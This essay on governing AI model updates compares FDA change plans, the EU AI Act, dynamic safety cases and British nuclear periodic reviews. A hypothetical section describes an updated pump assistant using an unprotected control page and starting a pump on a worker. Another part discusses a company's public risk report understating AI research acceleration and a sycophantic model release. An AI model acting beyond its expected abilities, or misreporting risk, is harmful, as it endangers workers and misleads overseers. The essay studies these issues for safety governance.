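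Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most makers of AI devices do not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), and called this a "missed opportunity" (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). One possible reason is that a company has to know its future updates in some detail when it first applies.

An ALARP argument would need more than a set of performance limits. Suppose a plan allows the pump assistant to give wrong instructions in up to 0.2% of answers, and an update raises the rate from 0.15% to 0.19%. The update is within the limit but would add 400 wrong answers per million. The firm could avoid them by keeping the old version, so it would have to show that the cost of keeping it was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The FDA's test is closer to ALARP than a fixed limit is, because the manufacturer has to explain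 why the changed device will remain as safe and effective as the unchanged one.

### Planned changes under the EU's AI Act

Before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after any "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a change is substantial only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and if it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

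The Act has a more specific exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to such a system are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in its technical documents. The Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory note, describes these systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That does not clearly describe a hosted model whose developer trains and releases each new version. A provider building on such a model would probably have to rely on the general definition, which also excludes planned changes but gives less guidance on how precisely to describe them.

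The biggest difference from the American system is who approves the range. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale. For most high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, including critical infrastructure, the provider does the assessment itself. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the range. A very broad description of future updates could let a provider avoid a lot of reassessment, and no independent reviewer would have to agree to it first.

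The European Union's July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules for the listed uses to December 2027 and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws to 2 August 2028. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives providers a reason to keep an old design even when changing it would make the system safer.

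A planned change to one product can also cause trouble in another. Schnurr imagines a hospital that uses AI systems from several suppliers. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, another uses that score to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first supplier retrains its system on newer patient records, as planned, and its scores become more accurate for elderly people. But the ward system's supplier tested it with the old scores, so it may now work less well without having changed. Patients may therefore be less safe even though no single product has undergone a substantial modification.

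The pump assistant has the same weakness, because it depends on a model that another company updates. A developer's plan should therefore cover how it will warn customers about a new version and how long they will have to test it before the old one is withdrawn.

General-purpose systems fit the EU's rule poorly because most have never had a conformity assessment for a stated purpose, so there is no assessed version to compare an update with. Schnurr asks the Commission for guidance on this and suggests it consider a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. Schnurr also wants routine updates to stay outside the regime, so that providers are not afraid to improve their products. The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe. Apple, Microsoft and others gave support or input to the centre's work on this subject, though the views in the paper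 are Schnurr's own. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modifications.

### Dynamic safety cases

A plan made in advance depends on predictions about how the changed system will behave. In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed using a "dynamic safety case" to check such predictions throughout a system's life. Its owner identifies the uncertain parts of the safety argument, monitors them in operation, analyses the results, and responds by changing the system or the argument.

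*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Carmen Cârlan and colleagues, was the first detailed proposal to apply the method to frontier models. The developer links each claim in its safety case to supporting evidence and to indicators it measures while the model is in use. An indicator that crosses a set limit triggers a review of the parts of the argument that depend on it.

Suppose a developer claims its filters stop at least 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, and uses this to support a wider claim that severe misuse is unlikely. If a weekly test finds that the filters stop only 97%, the software marks both claims for revision. It leaves the claims about maintenance advice unmarked, so staff can see which part of the case needs work.

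Much of the technique comes from self-driving vehicles, where the safety standard UL 4600 calls such measurements "safety performance indicators". *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes their purpose as moving a safety case from the "world as imagined" to the "world as observed".

A trigger shows that part of an argument may be wrong, but not how much more dangerous the system has become. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), which builds on its authors' earlier work on dynamic safety cases, criticizes existing methods for this limitation. The limitation matters for ALARP because a developer needs some idea of the extra risk to decide how much to spend on reducing it.

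*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses operating data to raise or lower a numerical measure of confidence in a claim, whereas simpler methods treat any breach of a limit as proof that the claim is false. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) links mathematical checks made during design to monitoring and later revisions of the safety case. Both build on methods for autonomous systems, so they offer little evidence about how well their approaches would work for a general-purpose model.

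Combining old and new evidence is risky when the model itself has changed. Suppose that the old version of the pump assistant gave 10 wrong instructions in 10,000 tests, and the updated version gives 6 in its first 1,000 answers. Together they give:

(10 + 6) ÷ (10,000 + 1,000) ≈ 0.15%

This is below the 0.2% limit, but the updated version's own rate is 0.6%, three times the limit. The firm should count the old results only if it has reason to think the update did not change this behaviour.

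### An update that stays within every limit

Suppose that the developer of the model behind the pump assistant has a plan that permits further training on code and technical documents, as long as three indicators stay within their limits. It trains a new version and gets these results:

| Indicator | Limit | Assessed version | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions on maintenance questions | At most 0.2% | 0.15% | 0.14% |
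| Dangerous requests answered | At most 1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Hacking tasks completed | At most 25 in 100 | 20 | 21 |

The update is within every limit and is slightly better on the first two. But the model has also learned to work out unfamiliar industrial control software from what is on the screen.

At the chemical works, the assistant has a web browser for reading manuals. The browser can also open a page, not protected by a password, that operators use to start and stop pumps. The old version of the assistant could not understand that page, but the new one can. When a fitter asks it to get a pump ready, meaning ready for repair, it starts the pump while a colleague's hands are inside.

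None of the indicators would have given warning. The maintenance test measures written answers, the request was not dangerous, and opening a page without a password does not require hacking. The chemical company had been relying on the model's inability to use the page, and nobody had written that assumption down.

The FDA's requirement to list each change would help only if the developer knew what it was adding. In this case, the developer listed the training but did not expect its result. Retraining Caption Guidance could not have this kind of unexpected result, because it changes how well the software guides an ultrasound probe and cannot give the software control of a pump.

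Habli and colleagues quote a definition of an AI system's capabilities that covers both the range of tasks it can perform and how well it performs them. A developer can set a limit on how well a model performs a known task and analyse the model at that limit, but cannot do the same for the range of tasks, because nobody has a complete list from which to pick the worst task.

Advance approval still suits changes that should not affect a model's abilities, such as storing the weights at lower precision, rewording instructions or replacing a filter, provided that tests confirm the abilities are unchanged. It also suits retraining for a narrow product with one measurable task.

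The software firm can sometimes protect people against a model's new abilities without predicting them. It could assume that the model will do the most harmful thing its permissions allow, which is a true bounding case because the worst behaviour is known. If the browser can open only the manuals, the model cannot start a pump, however capable it becomes. But this works only when the worst behaviour is tolerable. The worst advice the assistant could give is to open a pressurised pump, and restricting its tools would not stop a fitter from following that advice.

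### Broad tests and staged release

Supporters of advance approval can fairly reply that three indicators are too few. A developer could run hundreds of tests on each update, covering many subjects and tools, to look for any unexpected gain, and could also have experts explore the model without a script. In the example, a test involving industrial software would have revealed the new ability, even if nobody had connected it with pumps.

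Broad testing produces false alarms, but the developer can filter out most of them by repeating the tests that raise an alarm. If it runs 500 tests and each has a 1% chance of showing a gain by luck, it should expect five false alarms per update. If it repeats those five tests with new questions, it should expect a second false alarm only about once every 20 updates. That is few enough for the developer to investigate every ability that shows a gain in both rounds. It will still miss any ability that none of the 500 tests covers.

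Staged release may catch some of these. The developer first gives the update to a few users, watches what happens, and then extends it to more. Schnurr describes companies putting unreleased models on public comparison sites, sending a random share of their users to a new version, or offering private previews to selected customers. Private previews can reveal problems in specialised work that ordinary tests would miss, so a chemical company would be a useful customer to include.

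How much a stage reveals depends on how common the harm is. Suppose that a service handles 10 million conversations a day and sends 1% of them to the update for a week:

| How often the update causes harm | Expected cases in the trial week | Chance of seeing none | Cases a day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 conversations | 7 | 0.1% | 100 |
| Once in 10 million conversations | 0.07 | 93% | 1 |

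The trial would almost certainly expose the first problem if someone recognised the harm and reported it, but would probably miss the second. It is also less likely to reveal deliberate misuse, since people who would misuse the model may not be in the trial or may wait until it ends. The developer also has to know what to look for, because users may like a flawed update, as those who tried OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update before its launch did.

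The legal position of these trials in the EU is unclear. The AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a regulated route for real-world tests, which requires a written plan and participants' informed consent, but Schnurr finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. Calling a release a trial would matter less under the British duty, because an injury during a trial is as serious as one after full release. A developer would therefore have to finish its ordinary safety tests before the first stage.

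Staged release of a hosted model has few drawbacks beyond some delay, so a developer would need a good reason to skip it. A developer that publishes its weights can run a hosted trial first, but it cannot publish the weights in stages. In either case, the plan should state how long each stage lasts, which results would stop the release, and who has the authority to stop it. If the trial reveals a new ability, the developer should hold the update at that stage until it has assessed the ability. It need not retest anything the update has not affected. Schnurr finds the same principle in the EU's general guide to product rules.

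## Periodic review and re-justification

A plan that approves changes in advance depends on what its writers knew at the time. Attackers later find new methods, safeguards get cheaper, and small approved changes add up. Nuclear plants have a similar problem, so about every ten years British operators re-examine the whole of each plant and make a new case for continuing to run it.

### What a nuclear review covers

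Licence Condition 15 requires the operator of a British nuclear site to arrange the "periodic and systematic review and reassessment of safety cases". In *LC 15*, a guide for inspectors published in December 2025, ONR expects short-term reviews (often yearly), a full review about every ten years, and extra reviews after incidents. ONR can also order a review, though it rarely needs to.

According to ONR's *Periodic Safety Review (PSR)* (2022), the full review should establish how far the plant meets current good practice, whether the safety case still describes the plant and keeps risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and whether the plant will stay safe until the next review. It should also identify improvements. ONR wants the manager who owns the safety case to lead the work and does not accept a review that merely defends existing practice.

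The IAEA divides the subject into 14 safety factors in five groups. The AI equivalents are only suggestions.

| Group | Safety factors | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Design, actual condition of equipment, ability of equipment to work in an accident, ageing | The weights, filters and scaffold as they actually run |
| Safety analysis | Deterministic analysis, probabilistic analysis, hazards such as fire and flood | Analysis of misuse and mistakes, and the tests behind it |
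| Performance and experience | The plant's own record, lessons from other plants and research | Incidents and complaints, including other developers' |
| Management | Organisation and safety culture, procedures, human factors, emergency planning | Who can stop a release, and how quickly |
| Environment | Radiological impact | Harm to people who do not use the model |

In a periodic review, the operator compares the plant with the standards for a new one, even if nothing has broken or changed. The operator ranks the shortfalls by their effect on safety, then corrects each one or justifies leaving it. Licence Condition 22, by contrast, applies only when somebody proposes a modification.

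This comparison would matter for old AI models that developers keep available for customers who have pinned them. Suppose the pump assistant runs on an 18-month-old version, and the developer's newest models have a better filter. The developer would have to assess whether the filter could also protect the old version, and explain why if it didn't add it.

A review also needs a cut-off date, after which the operator stops considering new standards and information, because otherwise the review might never finish. The review looks ahead at least ten years and covers such things as ageing parts and the supply of spares. It also considers the rest of the plant's life in less detail. The operator normally submits its findings a year before ONR is due to give its view. It should make the improvements by then if it can, and otherwise within two more years unless it has a strong case for taking longer.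 If the review finds a serious problem, the operator must act at once, which may mean shutting down.

Between full reviews, ONR normally expects an interim review every one to three years. The interim review assesses the combined effect of modifications, incidents and organisational changes since the previous review, and checks that the safety case is still valid. An operator can spread most of the work over the decade this way, but still needs the full review because a series of separate checks is unlikely to show that the plant will be safe for the next ten years.

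### Why ten years

ONR considers the ten-year interval appropriate because several kinds of change are likely within that time, though statute does not explicitly require it. Most of these changes happen much faster in AI. The periods in the table are rough.

| What ONR expects to change within ten years | What changes for an AI model | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Standards, technology, knowledge and methods of analysis | Safety policies, attack methods and tests | Weeks to months |
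| The plant, through accumulated modifications | Weights, instructions, filters and routing | Days to months |
| Equipment, through ageing | The weights do not wear out, but their knowledge dates and people find ways past the filters | Weeks to months |
| Operating experience | Records of failures across many conversations | Days to weeks |
| How people use the plant | New tools, new customers and teams of agents | Weeks |
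| Leadership and management | Who approves releases and owns the risk | Months to years |
| Organisation, staffing and experience | Rapid hiring and the loss of people who understand older models | Months |
| The surroundings of the plant | Other AI systems, connected software and the people who attack it | Weeks to months |

Anthropic's own standards show how quickly the first row can change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July. Tests also become outdated. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a cybersecurity writer, notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated: models scored too highly for the tests to measure further progress.

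A developer's management may stay the same for years, unlike the other factors under review. A full review still should not wait that long, because the faster changes could undermine the safety case much sooner.

### The cracks at Hunterston B

Hunterston B in Ayrshire had two advanced gas-cooled reactors, a British design with a core made of several thousand graphite bricks. The graphite slows neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue. It also forms the channels for the fuel and for the control rods, which drop into the core to stop the reaction. Nobody can replace the bricks, so their condition limits the reactor's life.

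The station began operating in 1976 with an expected life of 25 years, and its early safety cases relied on an essentially intact graphite core. But radiation first shrinks graphite and later makes it swell. The stress can crack a brick, starting at its keyways, the slots that lock it to its neighbours. Engineers expected this cracking late in the reactors' lives. If enough bricks cracked, an earthquake might distort the control rod channels and stop the rods from dropping.

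EDF, which ran Hunterston B, found cracks in two bricks of one reactor in October 2014 and in three bricks of the other in November 2015. In early 2017, ONR accepted a periodic review for Hunterston B and its sister station, Hinkley Point B, together with a revised safety case for the graphite. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the case set a limit of 20% cracking in the core and that EDF had added a different means of shutting the reactors down. Both stations were due to close in 2023, but how long ONR would let each reactor run depended on what the next inspection found. ONR also asked EDF to define the limits that would mark the end of generation and to develop better equipment for measuring the control rod channels.

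In March 2018, an inspection found that cracks in Reactor 3 were forming faster than EDF had predicted. The company estimated that there were about 370 cracks, more than the 350 it had allowed for that period of operation. The reactor stayed off for more than two years while EDF prepared a new case for a more heavily cracked core. ONR let Reactor 4 run for about four months from August 2019 and Reactor 3 for about six months from August 2020.

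That August, EDF announced that the station would stop generating by January 2022. ONR had not ordered it to close, but each further run would have needed another inspection and another safety case, and would have produced only a few months of electricity. Reactor 4 shut down for the last time on 7 January 2022, nearly 46 years after the station opened.

The ten-year review's prediction of the cracking rate was out of date about a year after ONR accepted the review. Safety did not depend on that prediction, because EDF had to inspect the core and shut the reactor down if the number of cracks exceeded a limit. The permitted operating period shrank from years to months as the evidence weakened.

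### When a review cannot support the whole period

An operator may be unable to justify running its plant until the next full review, perhaps because the industry has no experience of plants that old. ONR's general advice is that the operator must then show that continuing is appropriate and that risks are ALARP, which may mean running the plant in a safer way. The operator also needs to keep monitoring to reduce the uncertainty, do any necessary research, and plan cautiously for what to do if the evidence gets worse.

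An AI developer could similarly approve a model for a short fixed term. Suppose it can show that its filters work against current attacks but has no good evidence about attacks six months from now. It could approve the model for two months, test the filters every week with new attacks, and keep an earlier version ready. If too many attacks succeeded, it would restrict the model straight away. If it could not justify the approval again after two months, it would withdraw the model.

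A fixed term works only for a hosted model, because nobody can recall published weights when the term ends.

### Reviews that already exist for AI

Several AI rules and company practices include something like a periodic review. The table compares them with the nuclear version.

| Review | Interval | What prompts an earlier one | Scope | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear periodic review | Ten years, with interim reviews every one to three | An incident, faster ageing or an order from ONR | Plant, safety case and management | The operator, then ONR in proportion to the risk |
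| Model report update under the EU code | At least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Grounds to think that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds | Systemic risks of models on the EU market | The developer, which sends the update to the EU's AI Office |
| Anthropic's risk report | Three to six months | A material change in the risk from a single model | Catastrophic risks, including those of unreleased models | Anthropic, with outside review in some cases |
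| Summary under California's Senate Bill 53 | Three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | None specified | Catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models | The developer, which sends the summary to a state emergency office |
| US access framework of June 2026 | None | The planned release of a leading model | The model, for up to 30 days before release | The US government |

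The EU code does not require the six-monthly update if a model's capabilities, behaviour and means of acting have not changed. Nuclear practice is stricter because even an unchanged plant needs a review. An unchanged model can become more dangerous if people learn how to defeat its filters. The code's other trigger for an update should cover this case, but only if the developer notices the new risk.

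Release is a poor trigger for reviewing models that developers keep for themselves. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public one. The American framework would not cover such a model, whereas the California summary and Anthropic's own report could. The executive order behind the framework calls it voluntary and says that it does not create a licence. But the government has also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks, and an October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in all but name.

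Risk reports contain much more detail than most developers publish, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic both promises to make a good argument and decides what counts as one. Anthropic has since given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request outside review and approve the reviewers.

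The biggest difference from a nuclear review is how possible improvements are handled. Anthropic's reports consider whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and a separate "roadmap" lists safety goals that the company calls ambitious and does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic grades its progress in public, which is useful. Under ALARP, it would also have to list the measures it had considered, adopt every reasonably practicable one by a stated date, and justify leaving out the rest.

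### Anthropic's August report

In 2026 METR reviewed the parts of two Anthropic risk reports that covered automated research, the use of AI to develop better AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR (2026) published its review in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but criticised the company's use of staff surveys. METR also thought the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a more capable model that neither the report nor the review covered.

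The 186-page August report covered February to July. One of its main questions was whether the rate of progress had doubled. Anthropic's policy calls for stronger protections if the company observes or expects a doubled rate and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied effective compute by 9, a year at the doubled rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

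SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported the publication on 14 August. Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold, but with less confidence than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public text with what METR read in the private version. In the public text, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that it had exceeded two overall. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

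METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold. So the August report understated the acceleration mainly through its wording. Anthropic's staff had recorded the doubt, but the public text left it out.

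The report also went out of date quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day. Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was by then improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them, and that they attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces how the published estimates rose over a few weeks, from at least 1.5 in one Anthropic document to about 1.7 in another and about 1.9 in METR's analysis.

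Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold. On 10 November the company said it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. An earlier review of a different part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was even less independent. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It did not, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Reviewers of AI developers may have to accept such terms to see anything at all,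 whereas ONR can order an operator to do more work or to shut down.

### Working out an interval

One way to set an interval is to choose how much change a safety case can tolerate and calculate how soon it will happen. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put the growth in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, which means that developers need about one sixth as much computing power each year to reach the same capability. If a developer reassesses its models after a fourfold gain in effective compute, and efficiency alone provides that gain, the time *t* in years is:

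6ᵗ = 4, so *t* = log 4 ÷ log 6 ≈ 0.77

That is about nine months. The interval is shorter if developers also use more computing power. The table includes Anthropic's ninefold illustration and the effect of doubling each rate of progress.

| Gain in a year | Time to a fourfold gain | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 9.3 months | 2.4-fold |
| 9-fold | 7.6 months | 3-fold |
| 36-fold (double the 6-fold rate) | 4.6 months | 6-fold |
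| 81-fold (double the 9-fold rate) | 3.8 months | 9-fold |

A six-month review keeps up only while the yearly gain is below 16-fold, which is 4-fold every six months. A developer that speeds up its research therefore has to review its models more often.

The time that reviewers need makes matters worse. METR's review appeared 113 days, or 3.7 months, after the date of the models it discussed. If every six-monthly report took that long to review, the latest independently reviewed evidence would be 9.7 months old just before the next review appeared. Even at the sixfold rate, efficiency would have grown in that time by:

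6^(9.7 ÷ 12) ≈ 4.3

To stay within the fourfold limit, the developer would need to produce a report about every five and a half months or have a faster reviewer. ONR normally has a year to assess a ten-yearly review, which is a tenth of the interval between reviews. METR's review came out 83 days after the August report, which is nearly half of a six-month cycle.

Reviewing more often can also make each review worse. Anthropic (2026) reports that it once had to test its models every three months and finished one round three days late, having used the time to get better performance out of the models. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. Nuclear operators reduce this problem by collecting evidence continuously. Similarly, an AI developer could run automated tests on every update and keep the full review for matters that need more thought. If full reviews took place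 every nine months, interim reviews spaced in the same proportion as in the nuclear industry would take place every four to twelve weeks.

These figures are only a starting point, because efficiency describes the models that developers could build next. It does not improve a frozen model's weights, though the model's users may build better scaffolds. For the pump assistant, the software firm would do better to base the review interval on how often the model, the manuals and the pumps change.

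### The calendar and the trigger

Triggering reviews by change directs effort to where it is needed. The developer does not repeat old tests after a year without updates, or wait for the next scheduled review after making a large advance in a month. But the trigger works only if it is based on the right measurements, and the developer usually chooses what to measure.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a change that a capability trigger would have missed. The company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters against misuse, and then revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The gap did not make the models more capable, so no capability threshold would have revealed it. The company had not found it by the time of the February report either. A fixed review date is therefore a poor substitute for regular checks that the filters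 are running (the earlier discussion of dynamic safety cases covers continuous monitoring of claims).

If reviews are scheduled, a developer cannot avoid one by failing to notice a change, and outside reviewers have time to prepare. Nuclear operators use both scheduled reviews and reviews triggered by events, and AI developers have little reason to choose between them. A developer could hold a review at least every nine months, and sooner after a fourfold gain, a serious incident or the failure of an important safeguard. It would have to publish these triggers beforehand so that others could check whether it had followed them.

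### Reviewing a model after people have started using it

The obvious objection to periodic review is that it comes too late. A model can do serious harm in its first week, and a review nine months later cannot undo it. The objection is strongest for published weights and for severe misuse, where one successful attempt may be enough to cause such harm.

Nuclear regulators would agree that periodic review cannot replace approval before operation. Hinkley Point C has to pass its hold points before it starts operating, and its first periodic review will come up to ten years after workers load the fuel. An AI developer likewise has to finish its safety case before release. The American framework gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release, but its weakness is that it sets no date for examining the model again.

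Review is still worthwhile for finding problems that did not exist at release, such as the combined effect of many small updates that were each acceptable on their own. It can also find measures that used to be too expensive. Suppose the chemical company once considered fitting pressure sensors to its 600 pumps, so that the assistant could warn a fitter who was about to open one under pressure. At £5,000 a pump, the sensors would have cost £3 million and averted £100,000 of expected harm over their life. The company could refuse to fit them because the cost was 30 times the benefit.

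Two years later, a wireless sensor costs £100. Fitting sensors to all 600 pumps would cost £60,000, less than the value of the harm averted, so the company must now buy them. The assistant has not changed and nobody has been hurt, so without a scheduled review the company might never have checked the price again.
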